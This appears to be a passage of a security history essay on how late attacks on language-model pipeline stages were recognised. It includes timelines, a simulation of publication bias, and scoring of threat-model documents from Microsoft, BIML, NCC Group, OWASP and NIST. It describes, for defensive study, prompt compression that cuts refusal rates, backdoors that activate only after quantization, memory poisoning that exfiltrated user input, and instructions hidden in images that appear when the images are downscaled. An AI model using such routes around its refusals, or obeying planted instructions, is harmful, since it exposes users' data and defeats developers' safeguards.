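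| Model and compressor | Refusals without compression | Refusals with compression |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral 7B v0.2, ICAE | 62.8% | 10.9% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3, ARC | 20.5% | 9.0% |
| Llama 2 7B, ICAE | 97.4% | 85.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ARC | 96.2% | 36.5% |

Refusals fell in all four pairs. They also fell on two standard sets of harmful requests. Nobody had designed the compressed input to get around the models' training.

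Nguyen and Lin trace the effect to the way developers train compressors. A compressor learns to produce vectors from which a model can reconstruct the text, and it gets no credit for anything else. Earlier research had found that a model's tendency to refuse corresponds roughly to one direction in its internal activity. Nguyen and Lin estimated that direction, w, from uncompressed requests. For the activity h that a new request produces, they then computed the dot product

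s = w · h

A high value means the model is in the state that normally precedes a refusal. Harmful requests that the two ICAE models normally refused gave clearly positive values. After compression, their average fell below zero and was close to the average for requests that the models answer. The models still had the information about what the user wanted, but in a form that no longer triggered a refusal.

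They partly reversed this by adding a correction to the compressed vectors. For Mistral 7B v0.2 on one standard set, refusals rose from 20% to 81% at the strongest setting, above the 63% without compression. A small classifier limited the correction to vectors that seemed to encode something harmful, which kept refusals of safe requests near zero. The method works only for compressors with a fixed number of vectors, so it does not help the two ARC pairs.

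The study is a stress test because Nguyen and Lin compressed the user's entire request, whereas existing systems usually compress a long document and leave the question as ordinary text. The models they tested are also small and old by the standards of late 2026. The result is a reason to test refusals whenever a product adds a soft compressor, but it is weaker evidence that any current product has the fault.

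### Weights

Quantization rounds the numbers that make up a model. With a step size s, a weight w becomes

s × round(w / s)

so with a step of 0.1, a weight of 0.34 becomes 0.3 and one of 0.36 becomes 0.4. A model with 7 billion weights takes up 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 3.5 gigabytes at 4 bits, which can make the difference between needing a server and using a laptop. Pruning removes weights that seem to contribute little. Either method leaves a model that behaves almost like the original, and people generally assume that a safe original gives a safe copy.

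Researchers challenged that assumption as early as April 2021, when Yulong Tian, Fnu Suya, Fengyuan Xu and David Evans described backdoors, or hidden harmful behaviors, that stay inactive in the full model and appear only after it is compressed. Sanghyun Hong and colleagues published similar work on quantization later that year. Both groups mainly studied image classifiers. Testing the full model doesn't reveal these backdoors, and a person who later compresses it to save memory activates them unknowingly. The image-token study of 2026 found the same weakness in inspections run without compression.

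Researchers know less about the damage compression does by accident. Nguyen and Lin cite a 2024 study in which pruning and quantization changed how toxic and biased a language model's output was, even though the usual measure of quality stayed the same. In September 2026, *On the Efficiency-Safety Dilemma in Large Reasoning Models* still described research into such side effects as emerging, and said most of it covered general language models rather than those that reason at length before answering.

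Quantized language models came into wide use around March 2023, when the program llama.cpp let people run Meta's Llama on their own computers with 4-bit weights. The demonstrations of 2021 came about two years earlier, so the lag is negative, and weight compression is a clear exception to the idea that people look for attacks on a stage only after it is popular. Those demonstrations used image classifiers, but rounding works the same way in language models, so anyone who had read the 2021 papers had reason to distrust a quantized language model from the start. That makes the earlier date fairer here than it was for tokenizers, where the newer kind had problems of its own. Counting instead from May 2024, when Kazuki Egashira and colleagues demonstrated the attack on large language models, would make the lag a little over one year.

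## Is the pattern real, or does it come from how we look?

Researchers demonstrated attacks on weight compression and tool outputs before either was popular, but took about two years to demonstrate one on subword tokenizers. The table gives the dates for these and six other stages. It includes only events that involve a stage's use in language models, so it leaves out the old spam filters and web caches. The exception is weight compression, where it includes the 2021 attacks on image classifiers because they carry over directly. A dash marks an event that has no clear date or has not happened.

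| Stage | First release | Wide use | First warning | First demonstration | Entry in ATLAS | First fix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Subword tokenizers | 2015 | 2019 | 2020 | June 2021 | — | February 2023 |
| Retrieval | 2020 | Early 2023 | February 2023 | February 2023 | Undated | June 2025 |
| Tool outputs | March 2023 | May 2023 | February 2023 | February 2023 | 2023 or later | 2023 |
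| Tool descriptions | March 2023 | May 2023 | October 2024 | April 2025 | — | — |
| Prefix caches | 2023 | August 2024 | September 2024 | September 2024 | — | By May 2025 |
| Semantic caches | 2023 | 2025 | September 2024 | September 2024 | — | — |
| Prompt compression | 2023 | 2024 or 2025 | October 2025 | October 2025 | — | — |
| Context compaction | By 2024 | 2025 | May 2026 | June 2026 | — | — |
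| Weight compression | — | March 2023 | April 2021 | April 2021 | — | — |

The column for MITRE's ATLAS catalog is the least useful for showing when a stage was recognized as an attack surface. MITRE based some entries on incidents from 2023, including an attack through ChatGPT plugins, so those entries had to come after the attacks. An entry on retrieval, *RAG Poisoning*, has no date.

Counting from wide use gives these lags, where a minus sign means that recognition came first.

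| Stage | Lag to first warning | Lag to first demonstration | Does it fit the claim? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Subword tokenizers | About 1 year | About 2 years | Yes |
| Tool descriptions | 17 months | 23 months | Yes |
| Context compaction | About 1 year | About 1 year | Yes |
| Prompt compression | A year or so at most | A year or so at most | Probably |
| Prefix caches | 1 month | 1 month | Partly |
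| Retrieval | About zero | About zero | Partly |
| Semantic caches | Negative | Negative | Partly, because the warning about poisoning came later |
| Tool outputs | −3 months | −3 months | No |
| Weight compression | −23 months | −23 months | No |

People sometimes recognize a stage as an attack surface before it is in wide use. For five of the nine stages, the first demonstration came later, though for prefix caches the delay was only a month. The lags for tool descriptions are counted from ChatGPT plugins, not MCP.

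The nine stages in the table are a small, non-random sample. Each is there because it became popular and somebody published an attack on it.

### An invented history

Researchers and attackers both prefer targets that people use. A component that is never widely adopted may be just as weak as one that is, but few people will bother to attack it and fewer will write about it. This can skew the published record toward widely used components.

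Suppose developers release 1,000 stages on the same day. Every year each stage has a 10% chance of being attacked, whether or not anyone uses it. After five years, 100 of them become popular, and the rest never do. Researchers study only the popular stages, so they publish the first attack they see after a stage becomes popular and never learn of earlier ones.

The chance that a stage escapes attack for five years is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, so attackers hit about 41 of the 100 successful stages before those stages become popular. In the next five years they again hit about 41, including some of the same ones, and researchers publish these later attacks.

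| | Stages attacked in ten years | First attack before wide use | First attack after wide use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What happened to the 100 successful stages | 65 | 41 | 24 |
| What researchers published about them | 41 | 0 | 41 |

Popularity made no difference to whether a stage was attacked, and most of the stages that were ever attacked had been attacked before they were popular. But anyone reading the papers would find 41 stages, all recognized only after wide use and typically in the third year, so popularity would seem to have caused the attacks. Attackers also hit about 586 of the other 900 stages, but nobody wrote about those attacks.

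A weaker preference has nearly the same effect. If researchers notice one in ten attacks on unpopular stages, they publish an early attack on about 5 of the 100 successful stages and a later one on about 39, so 89% of these cases still fit the claim. They also publish attacks on about 86 stages that never spread, but those stages have no date of wide use, so they cannot appear in a table of lags.

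The pattern could still be real despite this example. Popularity probably does attract attackers, as Howard argued in 2003. But we would expect a run of positive lags whether or not the pattern is real, so it is weak evidence for the claim. Negative lags are better evidence against it, because a preference for popular targets can hide early attacks but cannot create them.

### Hindsight and claims of novelty

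Hindsight, by contrast, makes recognition look earlier than it was. Once an attack on tokenizers is famous, it is easy to find a 2004 paper on spam that lists "Tokenization" as a kind of attack. If that paper counted as the first warning, the lag for tokenizers would be minus 15 years. But a vague enough warning will eventually fit some attack, and because nobody keeps a list of the old warnings that came to nothing, there is no way to tell how impressive the successful ones are.

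Demonstrations can be dated more reliably than warnings because somebody had to make the attack work. A list of predictions written in advance is also useful because later readers cannot choose what goes on it. *Not what you've signed up for*, the 2023 paper on indirect prompt injection by Greshake and colleagues, contains something close to such a list: attackers might send instructions by email, hide them in images, save them in an assistant's memory, or trick users into entering them. All four methods have since worked against real products or been found in use. This is a good record, but people still read the paper because so much of it came true, and less successful forecasts from 2023 are harder to find.

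Claims of novelty make recognition look later than it was. Researchers have an obvious reason to call an attack surface new, and the five claims to be first on tokenizers show how often several groups can do so in good faith. Greshake and colleagues called indirect prompt injection "a completely uninvestigated attack vector", which was reasonable for language models but less so for planted text in general. A historian who dated the recognition of each stage by the most recent claim of novelty would find long delays everywhere.

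### The honeymoon in ordinary software

Records of ordinary software flaws offer a much larger sample. Clark and colleagues called the time from a release to its first reported flaw a honeymoon, and counted it as positive if it was longer than the wait between the first flaw and the second. If reports arrived at random at a steady rate, about half the releases would have a positive honeymoon. In their data, 431 of 700 releases (62%) did. The honeymoon was typically 1.54 times as long as the wait that followed, or 1.8 times for major releases. The share of releases with a positive honeymoon ranged from 49% to 71% by year.

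The result surprised them because users normally report ordinary bugs fastest just after a release, when the easy ones are still there. Reports of security flaws came slowly at first and then faster. Of the first flaws reported, 77% also affected earlier versions of the same software, so they had gone unreported, sometimes for years.

Clark and colleagues think familiarity explains this. An attacker has to learn how a program works before finding the first flaw, and can then use the same knowledge and tools to find the next. The researchers also suggest that news of one flaw draws other attackers to the program. They didn't measure familiarity directly, but honeymoon ratios for flaws in reused code were about half those for flaws in new code, as we would expect if familiarity sped up discovery.

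Some new versions shipped with a flaw that was already public in an older one, so attackers did not have to wait. Clark and colleagues put the share of such cases at about 21%. Including them weakens the evidence for a honeymoon. The median wait falls from 110 days to 83, and the median ratio falls to 1.0, which means the typical case has no honeymoon.

The study also has the same selection problem as the invented example. Apart from major operating systems and browsers, its programs came from lists of the 25 most downloaded, purchased or favorite applications. Clark and colleagues acknowledge that they focused on programs "in wide use". Their data can show that popular programs go through a quiet period after release, but not whether unpopular programs have a longer one.

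The finding about old flaws suggests that, for language-model stages, a late discovery date reflects when people started looking more than when the weakness became visible. For example, people who knew about the timing leak in older caches quickly found it in prefix caches once they looked. But familiarity doesn't fully explain the timing of discovery. Spam researchers had long known about attacks on tokenization, yet subword tokenizers were in wide use for two years before anyone demonstrated an attack on them.

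### Image scaling

Image scaling, which is not among the nine stages, offers a separate check. Many image-recognition models accept pictures of only one size, so a small program first resizes whatever a user uploads. Shrinking a picture discards much of its data, so an attacker can prepare one that looks quite different once shrunk.

*Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, December 2017) demonstrated this with a picture of sheep that became a picture of a wolf when resized for the model. The attack worked against the default resizing methods in Caffe, TensorFlow and Torch, three popular toolkits for building such models. The paper's stated purpose was to warn of "security threats buried in the data processing pipeline", so it named a stage other than the model as the target. It appeared about three and a half years before the first demonstration against subword tokenizers. Caffe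 dates from 2014 at the latest, and resizing was already common when the paper came out. The lag was therefore up to about three years, which fits the claim.

*Seeing is Not Believing* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, August 2019) automated the attack and showed that it worked on live image services from Microsoft, Baidu, Alibaba's Aliyun and Tencent. Baidu's service labelled a picture of a sheep as a grey wolf with 94% confidence. The attack did not depend on which model a service used, because it took place before the image reached the model.

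Defenses followed within about a year. Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020) presented one in *Adversarial Preprocessing* that they said would stop every variant of the attack. *Downscaling Attack and Defense* (2020) reported that turning on antialiasing, a standard smoothing option, removed the threat as the paper had posed it and reduced performance by only a couple of percent. By the end of 2020, the problem had been named and demonstrated on commercial products, and a simple remedy was available.

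The image-scaling attack reappeared in August 2025, when the security company Trail of Bits published *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems*. It described pictures that look harmless when a user uploads them but contain instructions that become readable once the system shrinks them, and that the model then follows. The attack worked on several Google products, including the Gemini web interface and Google Assistant, and on the AI service Genspark. In one demonstration, Google's Gemini command-line tool sent a user's calendar data to an outside address, though this relied on a setup that approved actions without asking the user.

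Trail of Bits credits the earlier research and says it mainly concerned older vision systems that required a fixed image size. The distinction is fair, since a wrong label on a photograph does much less damage than an instruction that an agent carries out. But the weakness and the kind of component were the same, nearly eight years after the first demonstration. Both the 2017 paper and the 2025 post recommend restricting the size of uploads. The 2017 paper also suggested switching to a more robust resizing method, but Trail of Bits warns against relying on that.

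Image scaling fits the claim both times, because each demonstration came after wide use. In 2025, however, the weakness was already known, so the delay did not come from waiting for someone to discover it. A list of published attacks on image preprocessing would have been enough to raise the question before Google released those products.

### Agents' long-term memory

An assistant with long-term memory stores facts and instructions from one conversation and uses them in later ones. An outsider who plants a false entry through a web page or email can influence the assistant long after that page or email is gone. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) attributes the danger to agents that retrieve entries without checking where they came from.

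OpenAI began testing memory with a small group of ChatGPT users on February 13, 2024, and extended it to free and most paying users by September 5, according to its announcement, *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024), so September 2024 is a reasonable date for wide use. In the announcement, OpenAI discussed privacy, bias and sensitive details such as health, but not the possibility that a stranger might write to the memory.

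Researchers had already demonstrated that possibility. In 2023, at least 16 months before wide use, a mock assistant built by Greshake and colleagues reinfected itself from its own notes. They mentioned that Bing Chat and various plugins were already experimenting with persistent storage. In July 2024, *AgentPoison* reported attacks on the memory or knowledge bases of three agents.

Johann Rehberger found that a web page could plant false memories in ChatGPT, and he reported this to OpenAI in May 2024, as he recounts in Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*. OpenAI closed the report as a model safety issue, not a security concern. In June he sent a demonstration in which a planted memory made the ChatGPT app for Mac send everything the user typed, in that conversation and all later ones, to an outside server. OpenAI's September fix stopped the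 leak, according to Rehberger, but a web page could still plant a memory.

Memory is therefore a clear counterexample to the claim. The first demonstration, the first report about a major product and a working attack on that product all came before memory was widely used. They had limited effect, since OpenAI extended the feature to nearly everyone in the same month that it fixed only part of the problem.

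Judged by later events, the same stage could easily appear to fit the pattern. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) listed memory poisoning among the new techniques in ATLAS by October 2025, about 13 months after the stage came into wide use. The same update began grading techniques by the evidence for them. "Feasible" means that an attack has worked in research, "demonstrated" that it has worked on a realistic system, and "realized" that a threat actor has used it in a real incident.

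In February 2026, Microsoft (2026) reported finding, over 60 days, 50 different prompts from 31 companies, written to make AI assistants remember the companies as trusted sources. The companies had put the prompts behind buttons labeled "Summarize with AI", and at least one tool for making such buttons was marketed as a way to improve a site's ranking with language models. This resembles the search spam of 2005 more than spying. Microsoft counted attempts and found that their success varied between assistants and over time, so the figures do not show how many memories the companies changed. It also stressed that the companies were legitimate businesses, not threat actors, so it is unclear whether the case would meet MITRE's definition of "realized".

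Two years after OpenAI first tested memory in ChatGPT, Microsoft still described memory as "a new attack surface" in a post that cited MITRE's existing entry. In May 2026, *MemPoison* (2026) called memory poisoning "a previously underexplored attack surface" while discussing earlier work on it. Its contribution was narrower, an attack that still works when an agent stores only selected information. Dating recognition from these phrases would put the lag at 17 or 20 months, but the first demonstration came well before ChatGPT had a memory.

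## Did early structured analyses of machine learning name these stages?

Several groups have published lists of security risks in machine learning since 2019. A team that uses one of these lists to decide what to protect is treating it as a forecast, even though the groups did not offer it as one. We can therefore fairly ask whether the lists would have led anyone to tokenizers, retrieval, tool calls, caches or compressors before researchers demonstrated attacks on those stages.

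### Nine components and 78 risks

The most detailed early list came from the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning (BIML), which the software security specialist Gary McGraw co-founded. In *An Architectural Risk Analysis of Machine Learning Systems*, McGraw, Figueroa and colleagues (2020) argued that the field was repeating a mistake from the early days of software security, when engineers waited for somebody to find a bug, patched it and waited for the next one. McGraw said that very few people were paying attention to machine learning security at the design stage, according to Dark Reading's *Architectural Analysis IDs 78 Specific Risks in Machine-Learning Systems*.

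An architectural risk analysis lists the risks for each component of a design before anyone looks for particular bugs. Since every machine learning system has a different design, McGraw and his colleagues drew a generic one. It has nine components: raw data, dataset assembly, datasets, the learning algorithm, evaluation, inputs, the model, the inference algorithm (which runs the trained model) and outputs. They listed risks for each component and suggested ways to control some of them. They also listed ten risks for the system as a whole, bringing the total to 78.

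To use the analysis, engineers match the parts of their own system to the nine components and look up the risks. In the worked example, Google's 2016 translation system, some of the raw data comes from Wikipedia articles and news sites. Dataset assembly pairs sentences in two languages and splits their words into smaller pieces. Users reach the inference algorithm through the public service, Google Translate.

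The step that splits words into pieces is a subword tokenizer, so the analysis included one of the five stages from the start. But the example places it only under dataset assembly, which happens before training. The entry for inputs lists only sentences in the source language, although the tokenizer has to split those too. A team that followed the example closely could have thought tokenization was finished before any outsider entered text. McGraw and his colleagues partly made up for this elsewhere by advising developers to prepare inputs as carefully as training data.

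### When is a vague mention a prediction?

The analysis ranks "encoding integrity" ninth among its top ten risks but uses the label for several different problems, so the ranking isn't clear evidence of an early warning about tokenizers. In the top ten, the example is a model that relies on metadata, such as details of the camera that took a picture, instead of learning the real task. Under raw data, the label covers data that do not represent the problem, and under dataset assembly, it covers accents that disappear when software converts Spanish text to a simpler character set.

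Shostack reviewed the analysis in *Threat Model Thursday* on the Shostack + Friends Blog and thought "encoding integrity" was about selecting data. In 2024, Rik Farrow interviewed McGraw for the computing association USENIX and said he had trouble understanding the term. McGraw replied that to him it "speaks to tokenization" and also concerns embedding. By then, researchers had already published work on glitch tokens and altered tokenizer files. Since an expert reviewer and the lead author connected the term to different parts of a system, it would not have reliably led an engineer to the tokenizer.

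Scoring these documents therefore needs a rule that does not reward vague wording.

- **Named:** the document identifies the stage, or describes what it does, and describes a harm that somebody could cause through it.
- **Class:** the document describes a wider group of components and a specific harm, closely enough that a reader would know to check this stage.
- **No:** anything else, including wording that seems to fit only once the reader knows about the attack.

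An analysis that mentions a stage as an attack surface counts as a forecast only if it came before the first public demonstration of an attack on that stage, because after that people already knew about the risk.

The rule excludes statements that would be true whatever happened. The security company Invicti quotes OWASP's 2026 list as placing the attack surface for prompt injection "everywhere a model reads untrusted input, which is to say everywhere". This is reasonable advice about a known attack, but a team could not use it to decide which part of its system to check first.

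### Scoring the 2020 analysis

**Tokenizers: class.** One of the 78 risks concerns text encoding. McGraw and his colleagues asked how a system expecting ASCII, a basic character set, would handle Unicode, which covers most of the world's scripts. This is the 2020 warning in the earlier table on tokenizers, and it came 17 months before Boucher and colleagues used unusual Unicode characters to mislead commercial models. The analysis also treats preprocessing as a security matter and warns that an attacker could exploit knowledge of how a system filters its data. It does not describe an attack on how words are split.

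The diagram has no box for retrieval, but one of the top ten risks covers a broader class that includes it. The sixth risk is the trustworthiness of data sources "both during training and during execution", especially public sources, which outsiders might manipulate. A web page that a system fetches before answering is such a source, so an engineer who took this risk seriously would have had reason to check retrieval. The analysis covered false or poisoned data but not text that gives the model instructions. Search companies had already dealt with planted text for more than 15 years, so the forecast was not especially bold.

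**Tool calls** were not named, though this stage is the hardest to score. Among the system-wide risks, McGraw and his colleagues warned about APIs, the interfaces through which programs send each other requests. They wrote that data may end up in a command by mistake, and that "when data and API information are mixed, bad things happen in security". Anyone who already knows about indirect prompt injection will find this a good description of it. But they called the API a system's "public front door", meaning the way outsiders reach the model, whereas in a tool call the model sends the request. Another entry covers errors that can spread when a larger system acts on a model's output, but it does not mention an attacker.

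McGraw and his colleagues did not name caches, though several of their entries come close. They advised operators to keep a log of queries and warned that the log could become a privacy risk. They described attackers who recover secret inputs from a model's outputs, but not from its response times. They pointed out that people who use a remote system expose their interests to its owners, but did not mention that they might also expose them to other customers. They also covered membership inference, in which an attacker finds out whether a record was in the training data. In the attack on prefix caches, the attacker finds out nearly the same thing about recent prompts.

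The analysis by McGraw and his colleagues did not name compressors. It noted that many image formats lose data and told readers to work out how this would affect their model. It also suggested considering what a representation leaves out, "sometimes for computational reasons". This would have been good advice for developers of prompt compressors, but it doesn't describe a particular harm. The analysis has no entry for shrinking a model's weights, which was already possible in 2020. It warns about downloaded models with hidden behavior, but a reader would respond by testing the full model, which would not reveal the compression-activated backdoors of 2021.

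The 2020 analysis contains two partial forecasts out of a possible five. A looser scoring rule would add tool calls and compressors, for a total of four, while a rule that counted only named stages would give zero. A claim that structured analysis did or did not foresee these attacks therefore means little unless it includes the scoring rule.

McGraw and his colleagues can't fairly be blamed for most of the gaps, because a diagram of existing systems cannot include parts that nobody has built. Retrieval-augmented generation got its name later in 2020, and ChatGPT plugins did not appear for another three years. The missing entry on image scaling is harder to excuse, because both of the early papers on that attack were already public. The analysis covers preprocessing and cites a good deal of research on attacks, but it does not discuss resizing or cite either paper.

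### An analysis or a tool?

Shostack welcomed the work as an important step but found the list hard to use. He could not tell which problems belonged under "data confidentiality" and which under "storage". He also thought the list mixed things an attacker could exploit, such as text encoding, with legal risks, which were more like consequences of something going wrong. He suggested testing how well the intended readers could use the document, and expected specialists in machine learning security to do best.

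His main conclusion was that it is "more usefully viewed as an analysis, rather than an analytic tool". A tool such as STRIDE, the checklist from the first section, gives a team questions to ask about any design. An engineer who added a prefix cache in 2024 could use it to ask whether the cache might disclose information to the wrong person. The same engineer would find no risk for a cache among the 78, because no component in the diagram corresponds to one. The engineer could still follow McGraw's approach by drawing a new diagram and working out new risks, but that takes much longer than consulting a list.

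Shostack also noted that the analysis covered the components but not the data flows between them. He thought including the flows would have reduced the overlap between risks but made the list more repetitive. The omission looks more serious now, because four of the five stages change or store what passes between a user and a model. A reviewer who asked who else could see or alter the data on its way to the model might have thought of retrieval or shared caches earlier. The analysis does include one system-wide risk that concerns flows, which is that someone tampers with data traveling between components on different machines.

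### Microsoft asked what a model could do

Microsoft had published its own guidance two months before the Berryville analysis. In *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies*, Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) listed 11 threats and, for most, gave defenses, a severity rating and a comparison with a familiar kind of attack. They also wrote questions for engineers and data scientists to discuss in a security review, because few people had both sets of skills.

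The guidance concentrates on training data and calls data poisoning the greatest security threat in machine learning at the time. It names none of the five stages, but it comes closer to describing tool calls than the Berryville analysis does. Marshall and his colleagues told reviewers to identify actions by a model or product that could harm customers "online or in the physical domain". They also asked whether an attacker could force a product to carry out specific actions. Their examples were self-driving cars and chatbots that trolls had manipulated. The same questions apply to an assistant that can send email, so tool calls score "class". The guidance appeared more than three years before Greshake and colleagues demonstrated attacks through tool calls.

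The other four stages score "no". The guidance includes a question about whether developers have defined a well-formed input, but the question is too general to point to a tokenizer. Feature squeezing, one of the recommended defenses, simplifies an input so that an attacker has fewer variations to try. The guidance describes this step, which discards information, as a protection and does not mention it as a possible target.

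Marshall and his colleagues also left out image scaling, although researchers had shown three months earlier that it worked on Microsoft's own image service.

### Two analyses from early 2024

By 2024, attacks through retrieved text and plugins were already well known, but a new analysis could still forecast attacks through caches and compressors.

On January 24, 2024, BIML published a second analysis, which covered language models. BIML says it adapted the original 78 risks and arrived at 81. Dark Reading's *Researchers Map AI Threat Landscape, Risks* (2024) reports that 23 of the 81 came from decisions hidden inside a model by the company that built it. McGraw wanted regulators to make those companies disclose more. The top risks he discussed with Farrow included models learning from the output of other models, training data too large to check, manipulation through prompts and, again, encoding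 integrity. None of the risks they discussed was specific to a cache or a compressor.

Two weeks later, the security company NCC Group published *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* (nccdavid, 2024), which treats the language model itself as a possible attacker. In its method, designers identify what the model can reach, then remove its access to anything an untrusted outsider should not have. The simplest version of the system has a database, two interfaces and a model that can reach the database. If the model can read records that its user cannot, the user may be able to obtain them through the model.

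This approach works well for tool calls because it follows the model's permissions. It names both plugins and retrieval, and describes how text from one source can cause the model to misuse another. It also lists problems with particular tokens, including glitch tokens, which is enough to count as "class" for tokenizers. All of these entries came after public demonstrations. The diagram has no tokenizer, so nccdavid seems to have taken the token problems from the previous year's research.

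One of the 25 entries is a partial forecast of attacks on prompt compressors. It describes systems that ignore any text beyond a length limit, so a long input can push out the operator's protective instructions. This truncation is cruder than LLMLingua's compression, but it causes the same harm that Liu and colleagues demonstrated for prompt compressors 20 months later. Compressors score "class" because an engineer who had read the entry would have had reason to check any component that shortens prompts. The method mentions quantization only as a way to reduce computing costs.

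nccdavid did not name caches either. nccdavid warned that an attacker's text could influence the answers other users receive, which is what a poisoned semantic cache does, but the warning covers data that the model trains on or reads, not stored answers.

### Catalogs of known attacks

The lists from MITRE, OWASP and NIST mostly organize attacks that are already known, so judging them as forecasts is a bit unfair, but companies use them to decide what to check.

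In October 2020, Microsoft, MITRE and other organizations published a threat matrix for machine learning, which MITRE later renamed ATLAS. Its columns are stages of an attack, such as gaining access or evading a model, rather than parts of a system. The matrix therefore doesn't show an engineer that a component such as the cache is missing, as a component diagram can. Entries can also be added late, as the one on memory poisoning was in 2025.

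OWASP published the first version of its list for language models in August 2023, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OWASP Warns of Growing Data Exposure Risk from AI*. The prompt injection entry already covered instructions from outside sources, and plugins had their own heading, as shown in HackerOne's *The OWASP Top 10 for LLMs 2025*. The list appeared three months after ChatGPT plugins came into wide use and six months after the first demonstration.

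The 2025 edition, released in November 2024, added a heading for retrieval. Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* says the new category, "vector and embedding weaknesses", covers retrieval systems and the databases behind them. By then, according to an article about the list by the security company Tripwire, retrieval was "the default architecture for enterprise LLM applications". The same edition dropped the separate heading for plugins but kept "excessive agency", which covers models with too much power to act.

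The 2026 edition has the same ten categories in a different order. Excessive agency rose to third place as developers gave models more tools. OWASP renamed "system prompt leakage" to "hidden context exposure" to cover anything an attacker can extract from the part of the input that users do not normally see. The full list in SC Media's *OWASP Updates Top 10 Security Risks for LLM Applications* has no category for tokenizers, caches or compressors.

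OWASP based the new ranking on both expert judgment and data from thousands of real incidents (OWASP GenAI Security Project, 2026). Using incident data should make the list better at showing where harm occurs now, but it may also make the list slower to include stages that only researchers have attacked, since those have no incidents to count. Expert judgment can still override the data. For example, prompt injection remained first even though the incident data gave it less support. OWASP attributed the weaker support to defenses preventing some attacks.

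NIST published a draft taxonomy in October 2019. McGraw and his colleagues' 2020 analysis described its three kinds of target as physical, digital representation and the machine learning approach itself. A tokenizer produces a digital representation, but so do a camera and a microphone, so the category is too broad to count as naming the tokenizer. The January 2024 edition added a part on generative AI that includes prompt injection. The next edition, in March 2025, has sections on indirect prompt injection and the security of agents, about two years after Greshake and colleagues' paper.

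McGraw criticized this kind of work in his interview with Farrow, accusing NIST of "piling up the attacks" and of believing that a system is secure if the known attacks fail against it. He is right that testing against known attacks cannot show that a new component is safe, but the criticism seems unfair to NIST. In the same month that BIML published its second analysis, Apostol Vassilev, a co-author of the NIST taxonomy, told Dark Reading that practically all existing defenses were "limited and incomplete" and that he expected a long contest between attackers and defenders.

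The table applies the scoring rule to six of these documents. The OWASP scores are based on the main categories, not on every example in the text.

| Document | Tokenizers | Retrieval | Tool calls | Caches | Compressors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft, November 2019 | No | No | Class (forecast) | No | No |
| BIML, January 2020 | Class (forecast) | Class (forecast) | No | No | No |
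| OWASP, August 2023 | No | Class | Named | No | No |
| NCC Group, February 2024 | Class | Named | Named | No | Class (forecast) |
| OWASP, November 2024 | No | Named | Class | No | No |
| OWASP, September 2026 | No | Named | Class | No | No |

All four forecasts describe a class, and every document that names a stage came out after somebody had demonstrated an attack through that stage. This is a rough check, much weaker than researchers' measurements of recall for STRIDE and MAESTRO. A long list is also more likely to match something, and many of BIML's 78 risks are unrelated to these stages.

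Caches are the clearest gap, although security researchers had known about this class of timing leak since the 1990s. Read generously, OWASP's heading on vectors could cover semantic caches, which also compare embeddings, but not prefix caches. OWASP may have left caches out because other risks are more urgent, since its list has only ten places and the vLLM leak received a low severity score. The analyses from Microsoft, BIML and NCC Group had no such limit on length.

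## Why did threat models leave these stages out?

No single cause explains why researchers attacked tool outputs so early and subword tokenizers so late. The table lists seven possible explanations. "Documented" means somebody has recorded evidence of the cause, for instance in interviews or in an actual diagram. "Inferred" means the cause fits the dates of the nine stages but nobody has checked it directly.

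| Explanation | Status | Stages it fits best |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Researchers studied the model alone | Documented | Tokenizers, caches |
| Engineers took the stages for neutral plumbing | Partly documented | Tokenizers, compaction |
| Teams built them for speed or cost, and security was nobody's job | Documented for machine learning teams in general, inferred for these stages | Caches, compressors |
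| Diagrams were too coarse | Documented | Tokenizers, caches |
| Systems changed after review | Inferred | Compaction, long-term memory |
| The relevant fields published apart | Inferred | Tokenizers, retrieval |
| Researchers gained most from attacking famous products | Inferred | None in particular |

### Researchers studied the model alone

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) reviews all 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning published at the four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Only 20% included experiments on real systems. The review describes most of the papers as "tunnel-visioning on a single ML model", although a model is just one component of a working product.

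Threat models in this field usually describe an attacker's goal, knowledge, capabilities and strategy in relation to the model. An attacker who knows everything about the model therefore counts as all-knowing, even if they know nothing about its preprocessing. Outsiders also often can't tell which part of a system failed. Apruzzese and colleagues give the example of Pajola and Conti's 2021 attack on Google Translate, where the fault could have been in the preprocessing or in the model.

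Real attackers had no reason to limit themselves to the stages that threat models covered. In July 2022, a security company's phishing detector marked 9,174 web pages as uncertain. Two of the researchers went through about half of them and collected 100 that might have been deliberate attempts to fool the detector. The most common tricks included blurring or cropping a logo, which stopped software from reading the text in the image. Phishers had used such tricks for decades. Nobody knows whether they were targeting a particular component, but the tricks interfered with a step before the detector's final decision.

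Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, compared research with practice on a larger scale. Between April and July 2023 they surveyed 271 people who work on AI systems and compared the answers with the threat models of the six most studied attacks. Two of these attacks interfere with training. Poisoning makes a model perform worse, and a backdoor plants a hidden trigger in it. Evasion misleads a finished model with altered input, and model stealing copies the model. The last two, membership and attribute inference, extract facts about the training data.

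All six attacks were possible on some of the respondents' systems, so the academic threat models had some basis in practice, but they assumed conditions that favored the attacker. In 13 of 16 papers on poisoning, the attacker could alter 10% to 30% of the training data, but fewer than 11% of respondents took that share of their data from public sources. In 25 of 40 papers on model stealing, the attack needed between 100 and 100,000 queries, a range that only 12% of respondents allowed. Companies tended to permit no queries, fewer than 100, or an unlimited number.

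The survey is weaker evidence about pipeline stages than its introduction suggests. Grosse and colleagues write that researchers study models in isolation while companies embed them in pipelines, but they take that point from earlier work. They asked who could access the training data, the model, its inputs and its outputs. They treated preprocessing as part of the data, and the answers to their question about whether the input encoding was secret were too vague to use. They also did not send the questionnaire to people who worked only with products like ChatGPT, who were probably the most likely to attach retrieval and tools to someone else's model.

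The survey question most closely related to caches and compressors was about energy-saving software, which about 34% of respondents used and another 24% sometimes used. Researchers have shown attacks that slow such systems down, but Grosse and colleagues found little work on the security of the libraries involved. The sample leaned toward Europe and North America, and the answers were self-reported.

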